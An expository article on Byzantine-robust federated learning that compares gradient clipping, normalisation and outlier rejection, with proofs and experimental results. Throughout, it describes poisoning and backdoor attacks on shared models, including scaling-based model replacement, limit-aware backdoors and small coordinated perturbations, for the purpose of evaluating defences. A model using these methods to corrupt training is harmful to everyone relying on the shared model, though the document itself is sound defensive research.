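# Limiting gradient length in robust distributed learning: clipping, normalisation and outlier rejection

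## How distributed training averages gradients, and what one oversized gradient does

Distributed machine learning trains a single model on many machines at once. Each machine, or worker, holds part of the data and works out how the model should change to fit that part better. A server combines the workers' results and updates the model. This spreads the computing load and lets hospitals, companies or phone owners train a shared model without handing over their records. It also gives every worker some influence over the model, including those with faulty software, corrupted data or a malicious owner. Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything at all, through malice or malfunction, and honest otherwise. The term comes from the "Byzantine generals problem" that Lamport, Shostak and Pease set out in 1982. Robust distributed learning aims to produce a good model even when f of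 the n workers are Byzantine and the server does not know which.

The crudest way for a worker to do damage is to send a very long vector. The server can respond with clipping, normalisation or outlier rejection. Clipping shortens every vector whose length (its Euclidean norm) exceeds a limit C. Normalisation rescales all vectors to the same length. Outlier rejection discards vectors that lie far from the rest and combines the others at full length. Clipping is also used in differentially private training, where added noise hides the contribution of any one person's data and C determines how much noise is needed.

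### From local gradients to a model step

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry for each model parameter. It points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction reduces it.

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe the standard round. The server sends the current model θₜ to all workers. Worker i computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on its own data at θₜ and sends it back. The server averages the gradients and takes a step whose size depends on the learning rate γ:

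θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

The next round starts from θₜ₊₁. In large runs a worker usually computes its gradient on a small random batch of its data, so the vector it sends differs randomly from its true gradient. Averaging over many workers reduces this gradient noise, which is one reason to average.

Sending a gradient for every step requires a lot of communication. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, addressed this problem for mobile phones, with upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less and processors that are idle while the phone charges. They noted that averaging the gradients and then taking a step gives the same model as letting each worker take the step and averaging the resulting models. They then let each worker take many local steps before the server averages the models. This method, Federated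 Averaging (FedAvg), needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds in their experiments, and *FDA-Opt* (2025) calls it the most widely used algorithm for the task. FedAvg relies on a common starting point. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models trained from different random starts, the averaged model performed badly. With a shared start, it fitted the full training set much better than either original model did.

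A worker in such a scheme can send its update, the change Δᵢ between the model it received and the model it reached, instead of its whole model. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) showed that the server can treat the negative of the average update as if it were a gradient, a "pseudo-gradient", and apply its own learning rate to it. FedAvg is the case where that rate is 1. An update adds up several gradients from different points along the worker's path, each multiplied by the local learning rate, so its length depends on the number of local steps as well as on the data. A limit C that suits gradients will therefore not suit updates. Whether it receives gradients or updates, the server still has to combine n vectors into one.

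### One worker against the average

The average offers no protection at all, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved in a few lines. Suppose that workers 1 to n − 1 send g₁, …, gₙ₋₁, and that worker n wants the server to end up with some vector U. It sends

gₙ = n·U − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁)

The honest gradients cancel out of the sum, and the average is exactly U. Unequal weights do not prevent this, because the Byzantine worker can compensate by dividing by its own weight. A weight of zero would exclude that worker, but the server would have to know which worker is Byzantine.

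The argument assumes that the Byzantine worker knows what the other workers send, which is the usual assumption in the field. Blanchard and colleagues give Byzantine workers full knowledge of the system and let them collude. Chen and colleagues also let them know the server's random choices, so averaging a random subset of the gradients is no defence either. Real attackers will rarely know this much, but researchers assume it so that their guarantees do not depend on the attacker's ignorance.

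Control over the result does not in fact require seeing the other vectors. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, studied a system with n workers in total, of whom the server picks m at random for each round. The server adds up the m updates and multiplies by η/n, where η is the server's learning rate:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (η/n) · (Δ₁ + … + Δₘ)

An attacker controls one of the m workers and wants to replace the shared model with a model X that the attacker has trained. The worker sends the update (n/η)·(X − θₜ). The server multiplies this by η/n, which undoes the scaling, so the new model is X plus the honest workers' contributions. Near the end of training, the honest updates point in many directions and roughly cancel, so the new model is close to X. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. It is a scaling attack, which multiplies a harmful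 update by a large factor. If η equals n/m, the server takes a plain average over the round and the attacker's factor n/η equals m.

In both of their experiments, the factor was 100. One experiment trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with η = 1 and 100 workers, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker's model labelled cars with a chosen feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds and classified other images normally. One malicious worker in one round immediately raised the shared model's accuracy on this hidden task to almost 100%. That accuracy then declined gradually, while accuracy on ordinary images did not suffer. Poisoning the training data without the scaling failed to plant the backdoor in one round. Over repeated rounds, an attacker who controlled 1% of the workers did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned their data.

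An update a hundred times too long should be easy to spot if the server can inspect it individually. But federated systems often use secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this hides an attacker's update as well as the honest ones. To limit lengths, the server needs some way to measure each update separately.

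### Five workers

An example shows how the defences differ. Four honest workers send the gradients (1.0, 0.2), (0.8, −0.1), (1.2, 0.1) and (1.0, −0.2), whose average is (1.0, 0). A fifth worker is Byzantine. The table gives the first coordinate of the result, which should be 1.0, for two gradients the fifth worker might send.

| What the server does | Fifth worker sends (−100, 0) | Fifth worker sends (−1, 0) |
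|---|---|---|
| Averages all five | −19.2 | 0.6 |
| Clips at C = 1.25, then averages | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Normalises to length 1, then averages | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Drops the longest vector, averages the rest | 1.0 | 0.45 |

With the long vector included, the plain average moves the model in the opposite direction to the correct step, and nineteen times as far. Clipping at 1.25 leaves the honest gradients unchanged, since the longest has length 1.20, and shortens the Byzantine vector to (−1.25, 0). The resulting average points the right way but is only a little over half the correct length. Normalisation gives about the same result. Dropping the longest vector removes the Byzantine one, so the average of the rest is exact.

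If the fifth worker instead sends (−1, 0), a vector of ordinary length, clipping leaves it unchanged. Normalisation gives 0.59 as before, because it uses only the vector's direction, which has not changed. Dropping the longest vector, which worked perfectly against the oversized gradient, now removes the honest gradient (1.2, 0.1) and keeps the Byzantine one. The result, 0.45, is the worst of the four, worse even than the undefended average. The clipped and normalised averages never give the right answer, but their error stays within narrow limits whatever the fifth worker sends.

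### Attacks that do not rely on length

The vector (−1, 0) is the honest average with its sign reversed. Experiments in this field use several attacks that are similarly hard to notice. In sign-flipping, a Byzantine worker sends the negative of the gradient an honest worker would have sent. This vector has a normal length but pushes the model towards a higher loss.

In label-flipping, the worker follows the protocol but trains on data with altered labels, such as a handwritten 2 labelled as a 7. It sends a correctly computed gradient for the wrong task, and the gradient's length need not be unusual.

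*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack in which Byzantine workers shift their vectors by no more than the honest ones already vary. Each shifted vector looks like a noisy honest gradient, but the shifts all point the same way, so they do not cancel in the average.

*Fall of Empires* (2019) describes inner-product manipulation, an attack that uses vectors pointing against the true gradient so that the combined vector has a negative inner product with it. The server's result can then be within a guaranteed distance of the true gradient and still move the model in the wrong direction.

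Baruch and colleagues found that these attacks could degrade a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50% when 20% of the workers were corrupt. The corrupt workers did not need to know the other workers' data, and no defence of the time detected them. The experiments in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) ran the "Fall of Empires" attack with vectors only a tenth as long as the average gradient. Clipping at any sensible limit leaves such a vector unchanged, and normalisation lengthens it.

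Small perturbations need noise to hide in, and this suggests a remedy. With worker momentum, a worker sends a running average of its own past gradients in place of the latest one:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ

Here gₜ is the worker's gradient in round t and β is a number a little below 1. If the noise is independent from round to round and the model moves slowly, the variance of the noise in mₜ settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times that of a single gradient, which is one nineteenth for β = 0.9. The honest vectors draw closer together, so a perturbation that was hidden among them begins to stand out. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) write in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* that researchers introduced momentum here to reduce this stochastic error.

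Momentum cannot remove differences that persist from round to round. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly the elderly, their gradients will differ no matter how many rounds each hospital averages its gradients over.

### How far honest workers disagree

Heterogeneity is the variation among honest workers' gradients caused by differences in their data. It matters because a Byzantine worker can always pose as an honest worker with unusual data, and the server cannot prove otherwise. No guarantee is possible without some limit on how unusual honest data may be.

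The usual limit is (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity. Write Lᵢ for the loss of honest worker i and L for the average loss of the n − f honest workers. The condition says that at every model θ,

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L(θ)‖²

where the sum runs over the honest workers and ∇ denotes the gradient. The left side is the spread of the honest gradients. G² allows for disagreement that remains even at the best model, where the average gradient is zero. B² allows the disagreement to grow with the average gradient.

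Older work bounded the spread of honest workers' gradients using G alone. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that this fails even for least-squares regression. In their example, two honest workers each fit a slope θ to one data point, and their gradients are θ and 0. The spread is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once θ is large enough. But the average gradient is θ/2, and its square is also θ²/4, so the condition that uses both G and B holds with equality when G = 0 and B = 1.

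### What a robust rule guarantees

A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with something whose error depends on the spread of the honest vectors and on nothing the Byzantine workers do. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, gave this idea the form that most later work uses. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

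where x̄ is the average of the vectors in S and the sum runs over S. In words: the squared error is at most κ times the spread. The inequality has to hold for every S because the server does not know who is honest, so the promise must cover whichever n − f workers turn out to be. A small κ is good. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest κ for which the inequality holds, and they found that several published values which had passed for tight were too large.

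The plain average has no finite κ. In the five-worker example, the spread of the honest gradients is 0.045, and including (−100, 0) makes the squared error of the average about 9,000 times that spread. A longer vector would make the error even larger.

The definition also requires the rule to output the shared vector whenever n − f workers send exactly the same one, because their spread is then zero. If four workers send (1, 0) and a fifth sends (−0.9, 0), the average, the clipped average, the normalised average and the average without the longest vector all miss (1, 0), so none of the four procedures in the table is (f, κ)-robust. Krum, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and the geometric median, which reject or outvote outliers, meet the definition. This helps to explain why clipping in robust training is so often applied before one of these rules. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in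 Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) traces this practice through the experiments of earlier papers.

No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). To see why, suppose each worker sends a single number, with n − f workers sending 0 and f workers sending 1. If the workers sending 0 are the honest ones, the rule must output 0. But the same inputs could also occur when the workers sending 1 are honest and f of those sending 0 are Byzantine. Then the honest average is f/(n − f), the spread is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², and the squared error divided by the spread is f/(n − 2f). With five workers, one of them Byzantine, κ is at least 1/3.

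### The error that no method removes

Together, the two definitions imply that the server's vector differs from the true average gradient by a squared error of at most κG² + κB²‖∇L(θ)‖². Gaucher and colleagues use this bound to treat Byzantine training as ordinary gradient descent with an inexact gradient. The B² term is the dangerous one because, if κB² reaches 1, the error may be as long as the gradient and cancel it, so the model can stall at any point. As long as κB² is below 1, the model makes progress until the squared length of its gradient is about the size of the remaining squared error, κG²/(1 − κB²).

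Allouah and colleagues, in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that this is close to the best that anyone can do. For any training algorithm there are honest losses, all within the (G, B) condition, for which the final model θ̂ satisfies

‖∇L(θ̂)‖² ≥ (G²/4) · f / (n − (2 + B²)·f)

provided that f/n is below 1/(2 + B²). The corresponding bound on the excess loss has G²/(8μ) in place of G²/4, where μ measures the least curvature of the loss. At f/n = 1/(2 + B²) the denominator reaches zero, and from there on no bound on the error exists. That fraction is the breakdown point.

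In the proof, one group of f workers has losses that pull the model towards a distant point z, another group of f pulls it towards zero, and the remaining workers pull weakly towards zero. Either group of f could be the Byzantine one, and the server cannot tell which because it receives the same gradients in both cases. The right model differs between the two cases, so any output is wrong in at least one. When f/n is at or above the breakdown point, z can be arbitrarily far away without violating the (G, B) condition.

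If there is at least one Byzantine worker and honest workers disagree at the optimum, some error remains however long training runs. With one Byzantine worker in five, the squared gradient cannot be guaranteed to fall below G²/12 when B = 0, or below G²/8 when B = 1. The usual limit of one half on the Byzantine fraction applies only when B = 0. It falls to one third when B = 1, as in the regression example, and at B² = 3 even one Byzantine worker in five is too many. These are worst cases, and a particular run may do much better.

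Some evidence suggests that the lower breakdown point matters outside the worst case too. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest workers, each holding images of only one digit, and between one and nine sign-flipping Byzantine workers. They tested four robust rules, each applied after averaging every gradient with its nearest neighbours. All four failed to converge once the Byzantine fraction exceeded one quarter.

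The error can fall below the lower bound only under a further assumption, because the bound covers every set of losses that meets the (G, B) condition, including some whose honest gradients are very large at the starting model. Allouah and colleagues showed in their 2024 paper on clipping that if the honest gradients are bounded at the start, a clipping limit that adapts to the received gradients can bring the error below the bound.

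## Clipping every gradient at a fixed length

The simplest way to clip is to choose one limit C before training and apply it to every worker in every round. The server replaces each vector x that it receives with

clip(x) = min(1, C/‖x‖) · x

and averages the results. The factor is 1 for a vector no longer than C, and C/‖x‖ for a longer one, whose length becomes exactly C.

### How far a Byzantine worker can push the model

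No clipped vector is longer than C, so the vectors from the f Byzantine workers add up to a vector of length at most fC. The server divides by n, so these workers contribute at most fC/n to the average. The bound holds even if they know C, see every other vector and collude. They reach it by all sending vectors of length C or more in the same direction.

Suppose gradients are clipped to length C = 1, the server's learning rate is 1, and one of 30 workers is Byzantine. This worker can move the model by at most 1/30 per round, so it needs 30 rounds to move it by one unit. Without clipping, it could move the model any distance in a single round. If it keeps pushing in the same direction, only the gradients from the other 29 workers can stop the model from drifting further.

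The honest workers' gradients usually oppose the attack, because they grow as the model moves away from the point it would reach on the honest data alone. The model stops moving when the clipped honest gradients add up to a vector of length fC that points against the attack. Their average then has length fC/(n − f), or 1/29 in the example. How far the model has moved by then depends on how steeply the honest gradients rise. If the attack changes something that hardly affects the honest workers' losses, their gradients barely oppose it, and the model can drift a long way.

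The server can also apply the formula to the combined vector. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, do this after taking the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. They clip because the server picks workers at random, so Byzantine workers may form a majority in one round even if they are a minority overall. In such a round, clipping keeps the step no longer than C, but the Byzantine workers may control the whole step rather than a share f/n of it. A tight limit also restricts how far honest workers can move the model, and Mai and colleagues try to compensate by training the model on a small dataset held by the server.

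### Backdoors that respect the limit

A backdoor attack is a good test of the bound because the attacker has a definite goal. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, roughly 100 images each, and treated each person as a worker. The server picked 30 workers per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s written by 30 chosen people, about 300 images in all, as 1s. Honest workers could hold correctly labelled images of the same kind, which could help them counteract the attack.

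Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the limit, C. To replace the model despite the averaging, the attacker has to multiply its update by about 30. It therefore keeps the update no longer than C/30 while training its backdoored model, shrinking the update back to that length whenever it grows longer, and then multiplies it by 30. The maximum length before scaling is 0.1 for a limit of 3, 0.17 for a limit of 5 and 0.33 for a limit of 10.

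In most rounds, at least 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. With an attacker in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. Sun and colleagues then kept the limit at 5 and added a little Gaussian noise to every coordinate, which weakened the backdoor but slightly reduced ordinary accuracy. They borrowed this step from differentially private training but used less noise than privacy would require. How much less is unclear, because the paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, while the figure gives it as the standard deviation, which would make the variance 0.000625.

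The backdoor also did much worse, even without a defence, when the attacker took part in only one round out of ten, which corresponds to attackers making up 0.33% of all workers. Sun and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may be possible under a length limit, since an attacker could search directly for the most harmful update of the permitted length or plan over several rounds.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested stronger attacks on the same kind of digit task, with 30 workers per round, and on a CIFAR-10 task with 40 workers per round, where the attacker wanted green cars classified as birds. In the fifth round, when the model was already accurate, a single worker multiplied its update by 30 on the digits and by 100 on CIFAR-10. Without a limit on update length, this planted the backdoor at once.

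Length limits of 4.0 on the digits and 5.0 on CIFAR-10 stopped three backdoor attacks designed with the limit in mind. The first was the constrained training that Sun and colleagues had used. The second, Neurotoxin, changes only parameters that honest workers rarely alter, so that later rounds do not undo the damage. The third, Anticipate, simulates several future rounds and looks for an update that will still have an effect after them.

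An attacker who took part in every round was harder to stop. With no limit, the attacker kept the backdoor's accuracy above 95% on the digits and above 80% on CIFAR-10. Limits of 1.0 and 5.0 prevented this backdoor too, with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy. But the limit had to be tuned to the task, since 1.0 worked well on one and was too tight on the other. Limits of 10 and 30 were too loose to be reliable, while limits of 0.1 and 1.0 slowed training because they shortened honest workers' updates so much.

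The attackers' influence also grows with their number, as the bound fC/n implies. Lycklama and colleagues tested this with a limit of 1.5 times the median update length. On the digits, the backdoor's accuracy was close to zero when attackers made up 6.6% of a round's workers and above 50% when they made up 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, it stayed low with up to 5% attackers and passed 50% when half the workers were attackers. With that many attackers, training on mislabelled data without scaling the updates worked nearly as well.

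### Rare inputs meet little resistance

The backdoors described so far targeted common inputs, such as ordinary 7s and pictures of cars. Many honest workers have such inputs, and their updates correct the model. Lycklama and colleagues compared these targets with two rare ones, 7s written in the European style and Southwest Airlines aeroplanes. The attacker wanted the aeroplanes, which do not occur in CIFAR-10, classified as trucks.

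Under the limit, an attack in a single round still failed, but an attacker present in every round slowly succeeded. Its backdoor reached 50% accuracy after 75 rounds on the digits and after 500 on CIFAR-10, while a backdoor on common inputs stayed below 10% throughout. When the attacker targeted images of random noise, the model learned the attacker's labels almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds.

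This attacker is nearly unopposed, as in the 30-round example. Honest workers have few or no such images, so the wrong labels do not raise their losses and their gradients do not counteract the attack. Lycklama and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a small pixel pattern to common images, which makes them rare. The backdoor's accuracy rose by more than 85% on the digits and by 25% on CIFAR-10. A tighter limit would slow such an attack, but it would also slow the learning of rare cases that honest workers do have, and the server cannot distinguish a false label on a rare image from a true one.

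### How many workers an attacker can control

The practical danger of such an attack depends on how many workers are compromised. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers have assumed far too many, up to 25% in leading attacks. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. To control a worker's update outright, an attacker has to break into the device and stay undetected, so they put the realistic maximum at 0.01% of workers. Poisoning a worker's data is easier, so they put that maximum at 0.1%. They base both limits on surveys and discussions with experts, not on counts of real attacks.

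Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks, which aim to lower accuracy on all inputs. With plain averaging, poisoning the data of 0.1% of workers reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%. Controlling the updates of 0.01% of workers did more harm, reducing accuracy on a set of handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%. They call the average "highly robust" on this evidence, but that is too strong when controlling one worker in 10,000 can lower accuracy by ten points.

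Clipping protected the model as well as rules that need much more computation, which supports using simple defences. With a robust rule in place, even compromising 1% of workers reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most settings. With no attack, clipping matched the plain average's 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 workers, while Krum reached only 46.9%.

The influence bound helps explain why clipping works so well here. Suppose an attacker controls a fraction p of all workers and the server picks m workers each round. On average, pm of those picked are attackers, and each contributes at most C/m, so the expected push is at most pC per round, whatever m is. With p = 0.01% and C = 1, the attacker needs at least 10,000 rounds on average to move the model by one unit, even if no honest gradients oppose the push.

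This finding is compatible with the success of backdoors on rare inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, and an untargeted attack harms every honest worker, so the updates from all of them counteract it. Lycklama and colleagues accept that attackers will be few. They estimate that an attacker would need more than 1% of all workers to take part consistently over many rounds, and they conclude that clipping is worth having because it blocks the easier attack, which needs only one worker in one round.

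The tests on rare inputs had an attacker in every round or in just one, so they don't cover an attacker who appears occasionally. If an attacker poisons the data of 0.1% of workers and the server picks 30 per round, a poisoned worker takes part about once in 33 rounds. Poisoning data was about as effective on rare inputs as controlling the updates directly, and a rare-input backdoor in the digit model lasted at least 200 rounds once it was in place. Small contributions might therefore add up from one appearance to the next, but neither study shows whether they do.

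The low fractions also rest on assumptions about who can join. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep out an attacker who registers millions of fake accounts. The fraction can also be higher in a small group. If a dozen hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 8% of the workers. For such groups, they found data poisoning ineffective even against the plain average. They think an attacker is unlikely to control updates directly there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software, but this judgement does not come from an experiment.

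### Proving that a hidden update is short

Clipping is easier to combine with secure aggregation than rules that compare updates with one another. Running a rule such as Krum on updates hidden by secure aggregation would require very heavy cryptographic computation. A length limit applies to each update separately, so each worker can prove on its own that it has complied. In Lycklama and colleagues' system, RoFL, honest workers clip their own updates and every worker attaches such a proof. The server discards any update whose proof fails.

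The proof builds on commitments. A commitment is an encoding that hides a number and that its sender cannot later pass off as the encoding of another number. For each entry w of its update, rounded to an integer, the worker chooses a secret mask r and sends the pair

(gʷ · hʳ, gʳ)

where g and h are public elements of a group in which it is hard to recover an exponent. If the server multiplies the first parts from all workers, it gets g raised to the sum of the entries, times h raised to the sum of the masks. The secure aggregation protocol reveals the sum of the masks and nothing about any single one. The server can then remove the factor with h and find the sum of the entries, which is feasible because that sum is a fairly small number. The second parts, multiplied together, give g raised to the sum of the masks, so the server can check that the revealed sum is correct.

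To prove that the update is short, the worker adds zero-knowledge proofs, which show the server that a statement about hidden numbers is true without revealing anything more. The worker commits to the square of each entry and proves that each square is correct and that the squares add up to less than C². Because the arithmetic runs modulo a large prime, a cheating worker could choose an entry so large that the sum of squares wraps round to a small number. The worker therefore also has to prove that every entry lies within the permitted range.

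This protection adds a lot of computation and communication. For an update with 262,000 entries, producing the proof took 157 seconds on a strong machine and 514 on a weak one. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each worker's proof, and each worker uploaded 75 MB, 72 times as much as without protection. For a CIFAR-10 network with 273,000 parameters, Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated that a round would take 2,250 seconds, versus 21 seconds for secure aggregation alone.

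Two changes shortened the round. Training in a random subspace with only 40,000 dimensions cut it to 208 seconds, but accuracy fell from 86% to 82%. Limiting the update's largest entry instead of its length lets the server wait until the workers have committed to their updates and then check a random sample of entries. This cut the round to 131 seconds, with an accuracy of 85%. Sampling does not work for a limit on length, because a single oversized entry could make the sum wrap round. With either change, the time still grows with the number of entries, and these networks were small.

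### Why a fixed limit breaks the robustness guarantee

A clipped average is not (f, κ)-robust. In their 2024 paper on clipping, Allouah and colleagues proved that clipping at a fixed limit C and then applying an (f, κ)-robust rule F is not (f, κ)-robust either, whatever the value of C.

Suppose all honest workers send the same vector x, of length 2C. The spread of the honest vectors is zero, so a robust rule must return exactly x. But clipping halves each honest vector before F receives it, so F gets n − f copies of x/2 and, because it is robust, returns x/2. The squared error is C² while the spread is zero, so no finite κ can satisfy the definition. The same failure occurs even when all n workers are honest and send x.

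The error in this example is mild, because x/2 points in the right direction and a larger learning rate would make up for its length. It is more serious when honest vectors differ, because clipping then shortens some and leaves others unchanged, which can change the direction of the average. Allouah and colleagues showed that this error is bounded as long as at least one honest vector is within the limit. If clipping shortens a of the honest vectors and leaves b unchanged, the robustness coefficient rises from κ to at most κ + a/b. A server with a fixed limit cannot guarantee that b is above zero, because at some point in training every honest gradient may be longer than C.

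Allouah and colleagues found that the effect of clipping at a fixed length depended heavily on circumstances in their experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One experiment had ten honest workers and three Byzantine workers. To make the honest workers' data extremely heterogeneous, they sorted the images by digit and split them among those workers in that order. The server averaged each vector with its nearest neighbours and then took a coordinate-wise trimmed mean. Clipping at C = 2 before these steps helped considerably against sign-flipping, but with the same limit the model failed to learn under label-flipping.

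Further runs with 15 workers compared clipping limits C of 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20 by their lowest accuracy over five attacks. With three Byzantine workers and high heterogeneity, C = 2 was the best of the four. Under extreme heterogeneity, its accuracy dropped to 25% and C = 20 was better. With four Byzantine workers, the accuracy of C = 2 fell below 50% even under high heterogeneity.

Allouah and colleagues attribute the failures to the clipping of honest gradients that have grown long. When honest workers' data differ greatly, an attack damages the model more, which raises their losses and lengthens their gradients. A limit that was suitable before then cuts off much of each honest gradient and introduces a large bias. On this account, clipping weakens the gradients that would correct the model. The server cannot choose a better limit in advance because it has no access to the workers' data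 and no knowledge of the coming attack. Under extreme heterogeneity with three Byzantine workers, the adaptive method ARC, which sets a new limit in every round from the gradients received, kept accuracy at 75%, compared with 25% for C = 2.

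## Choosing the clipping length from the gradients received

A server that cannot choose a good clipping limit before training can set one from the gradients it receives. In each round, it sorts the gradients by length and sets the limit C to the length of one of them. The rank it picks determines how many honest gradients it shortens and how long a Byzantine gradient can remain.

### Capping the f longest gradients

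Gupta and Vaidya (2019) applied this idea in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression* to a problem in which every honest worker's data exactly fit the same linear relationship. Their first defence drops the f longest gradients and adds up the rest. Their second, norm-cap filtering, keeps all n gradients but shortens the f longest to the length of the next longest.

At most f workers are Byzantine, so at least one of the f + 1 longest gradients is honest, and the cap never exceeds the length of the longest honest gradient. Because the data fit exactly, every honest gradient is zero at the correct model. The cap and the Byzantine workers' influence therefore shrink towards zero as the model approaches that point. Under a fixed limit C, those workers could still contribute up to fC/n to the average gradient, however close the model came.

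The guarantee needs several conditions. The honest losses must be convex and share a minimum, and each honest gradient may change by at most μ times the distance the model moves. The data must also be redundant: the average loss of any n − 2f honest workers has to curve upwards at a rate of at least γ in every direction, so that any such group could find the answer without the others. With suitably shrinking steps, the model then converges to the exact answer if

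f/n < 1/(2 + μ/γ − γ/μ)

Dropping the f longest gradients requires f/n < 1/(2 + μ/γ), a stricter condition than capping requires. When μ = γ, capping tolerates any f/n below one half, while dropping tolerates any f/n below one third. Capping's advantage shrinks quickly as μ/γ grows. At μ = 4γ, the bounds are 0.174 for capping and 0.167 for dropping. Gupta and Vaidya state the capping result but defer its proof to a later revision, and their simulation with six workers tests only the dropping rule.

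The shared minimum is the most restrictive condition because it means that G = 0. If honest workers' gradients still differ at the best common model, the cap stays above zero there, and Byzantine workers can keep the model away from that point.

### Limits at the median length

A server can also clip at the median length, which does not require a value for f. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) does this in its ClippedClustering method. The server records the length of every update since training began and clips new updates at the median of that record. It then sorts the workers into two groups by the directions of their updates and averages the larger group. Without the clipping, an attacker could multiply an update by any factor and remain in the larger group, because the grouping ignores length.

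Li and colleagues use the median because earlier work had found that it suited many federated learning tasks without tuning, and because Byzantine workers cannot control it while most workers are honest. But Byzantine workers can still move it. If a quarter of the workers are Byzantine and always send very short updates, the median falls to a length that about two-thirds of the honest updates exceed, and the server clips all of those.

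Even without an attack, a median limit shortens many honest vectors. If 11 workers send vectors of distinct lengths, the median is the sixth longest, so the server shortens five vectors in every round. If the server instead takes the median over lengths from earlier rounds as well, the number it shortens varies from round to round. For example, if updates become shorter during training, the long updates from earlier rounds keep the limit high and the server shortens fewer than half.

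This shortening did little harm to accuracy in tests with 20 workers. Without attackers, adding clipping to the grouping method reduced accuracy most on CIFAR-10 with very heterogeneous data, from 79.4% to 76.8%. In the other seven comparisons, clipping reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point or improved it slightly.

With five Byzantine workers, the results depended on the attack. In one attack, these workers sent the honest average reversed and multiplied by 100. This reduced the grouping method to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. With clipping, accuracy was 81.3% when the workers had similar data, but only 20.1% when their data was very heterogeneous. Against the small, coordinated shifts of "A Little Is Enough", clipping lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 10%, even though the workers had similar data. Clipping does not change the direction of any update, so it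 cannot alter how the server groups a given set of updates. It changes only their lengths in the average, which then affects later training.

An attacker who knows the method can also send a vector of exactly the maximum permitted length. Li and colleagues describe an attack that does this in the direction furthest from the honest average that still falls within the larger group.

### Adaptive Robust Clipping

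The method ARC (Adaptive Robust Clipping), by Allouah and colleagues, uses f to decide how many vectors to shorten. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It sorts the n vectors from longest to shortest.
2. It sets k to the integer part of 2(f/n)(n − f).
3. It sets C to the length of the vector in position k + 1.
4. It clips the k longest vectors to length C and passes all n vectors to a robust rule F.

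With 11 workers and f = 1, the formula gives 2 · (1/11) · 10 ≈ 1.8, so k = 1 and the server shortens only the longest vector. With 15 workers and f = 4, it gives 2 · (4/15) · 11 ≈ 5.9, so k = 5 and the limit is the sixth-longest length. When f is as large as possible, with n = 2f + 1, nearly half the workers may be Byzantine, k equals f, and the limit is the median length. ARC clips fewer vectors than a median limit would when f is small.

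The limit C never exceeds the length of the longest honest gradient. Since f is below n/2, the factor 2(n − f)/n is above 1, so 2(f/n)(n − f) is at least f, and its integer part k is also at least f. At least f + 1 vectors therefore have length C or more, and since at most f of them are Byzantine, at least one is honest. Byzantine workers can lower the limit by sending short vectors, but the server still shortens at most k honest gradients.

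This last fact preserves the robustness guarantee that a fixed limit destroys. The bound κ + a/b, for clipping a honest vectors and leaving b unchanged, now always applies: a is at most 2(f/n)(n − f), which leaves b at no less than (n − f)(n − 2f)/n. Dividing one by the other shows that ARC followed by F is (f, κ′)-robust with

κ′ ≤ κ + 2f/(n − 2f)

The added term is 0.22 for 11 workers with f = 1, and 1.14 for 15 workers with f = 4. No rule has κ below f/(n − 2f), so ARC at most triples κ. The same proof would work with k = f, and the added term would then be only f/(n − 2f), so the guarantee does not require ARC to clip as many vectors as it does.

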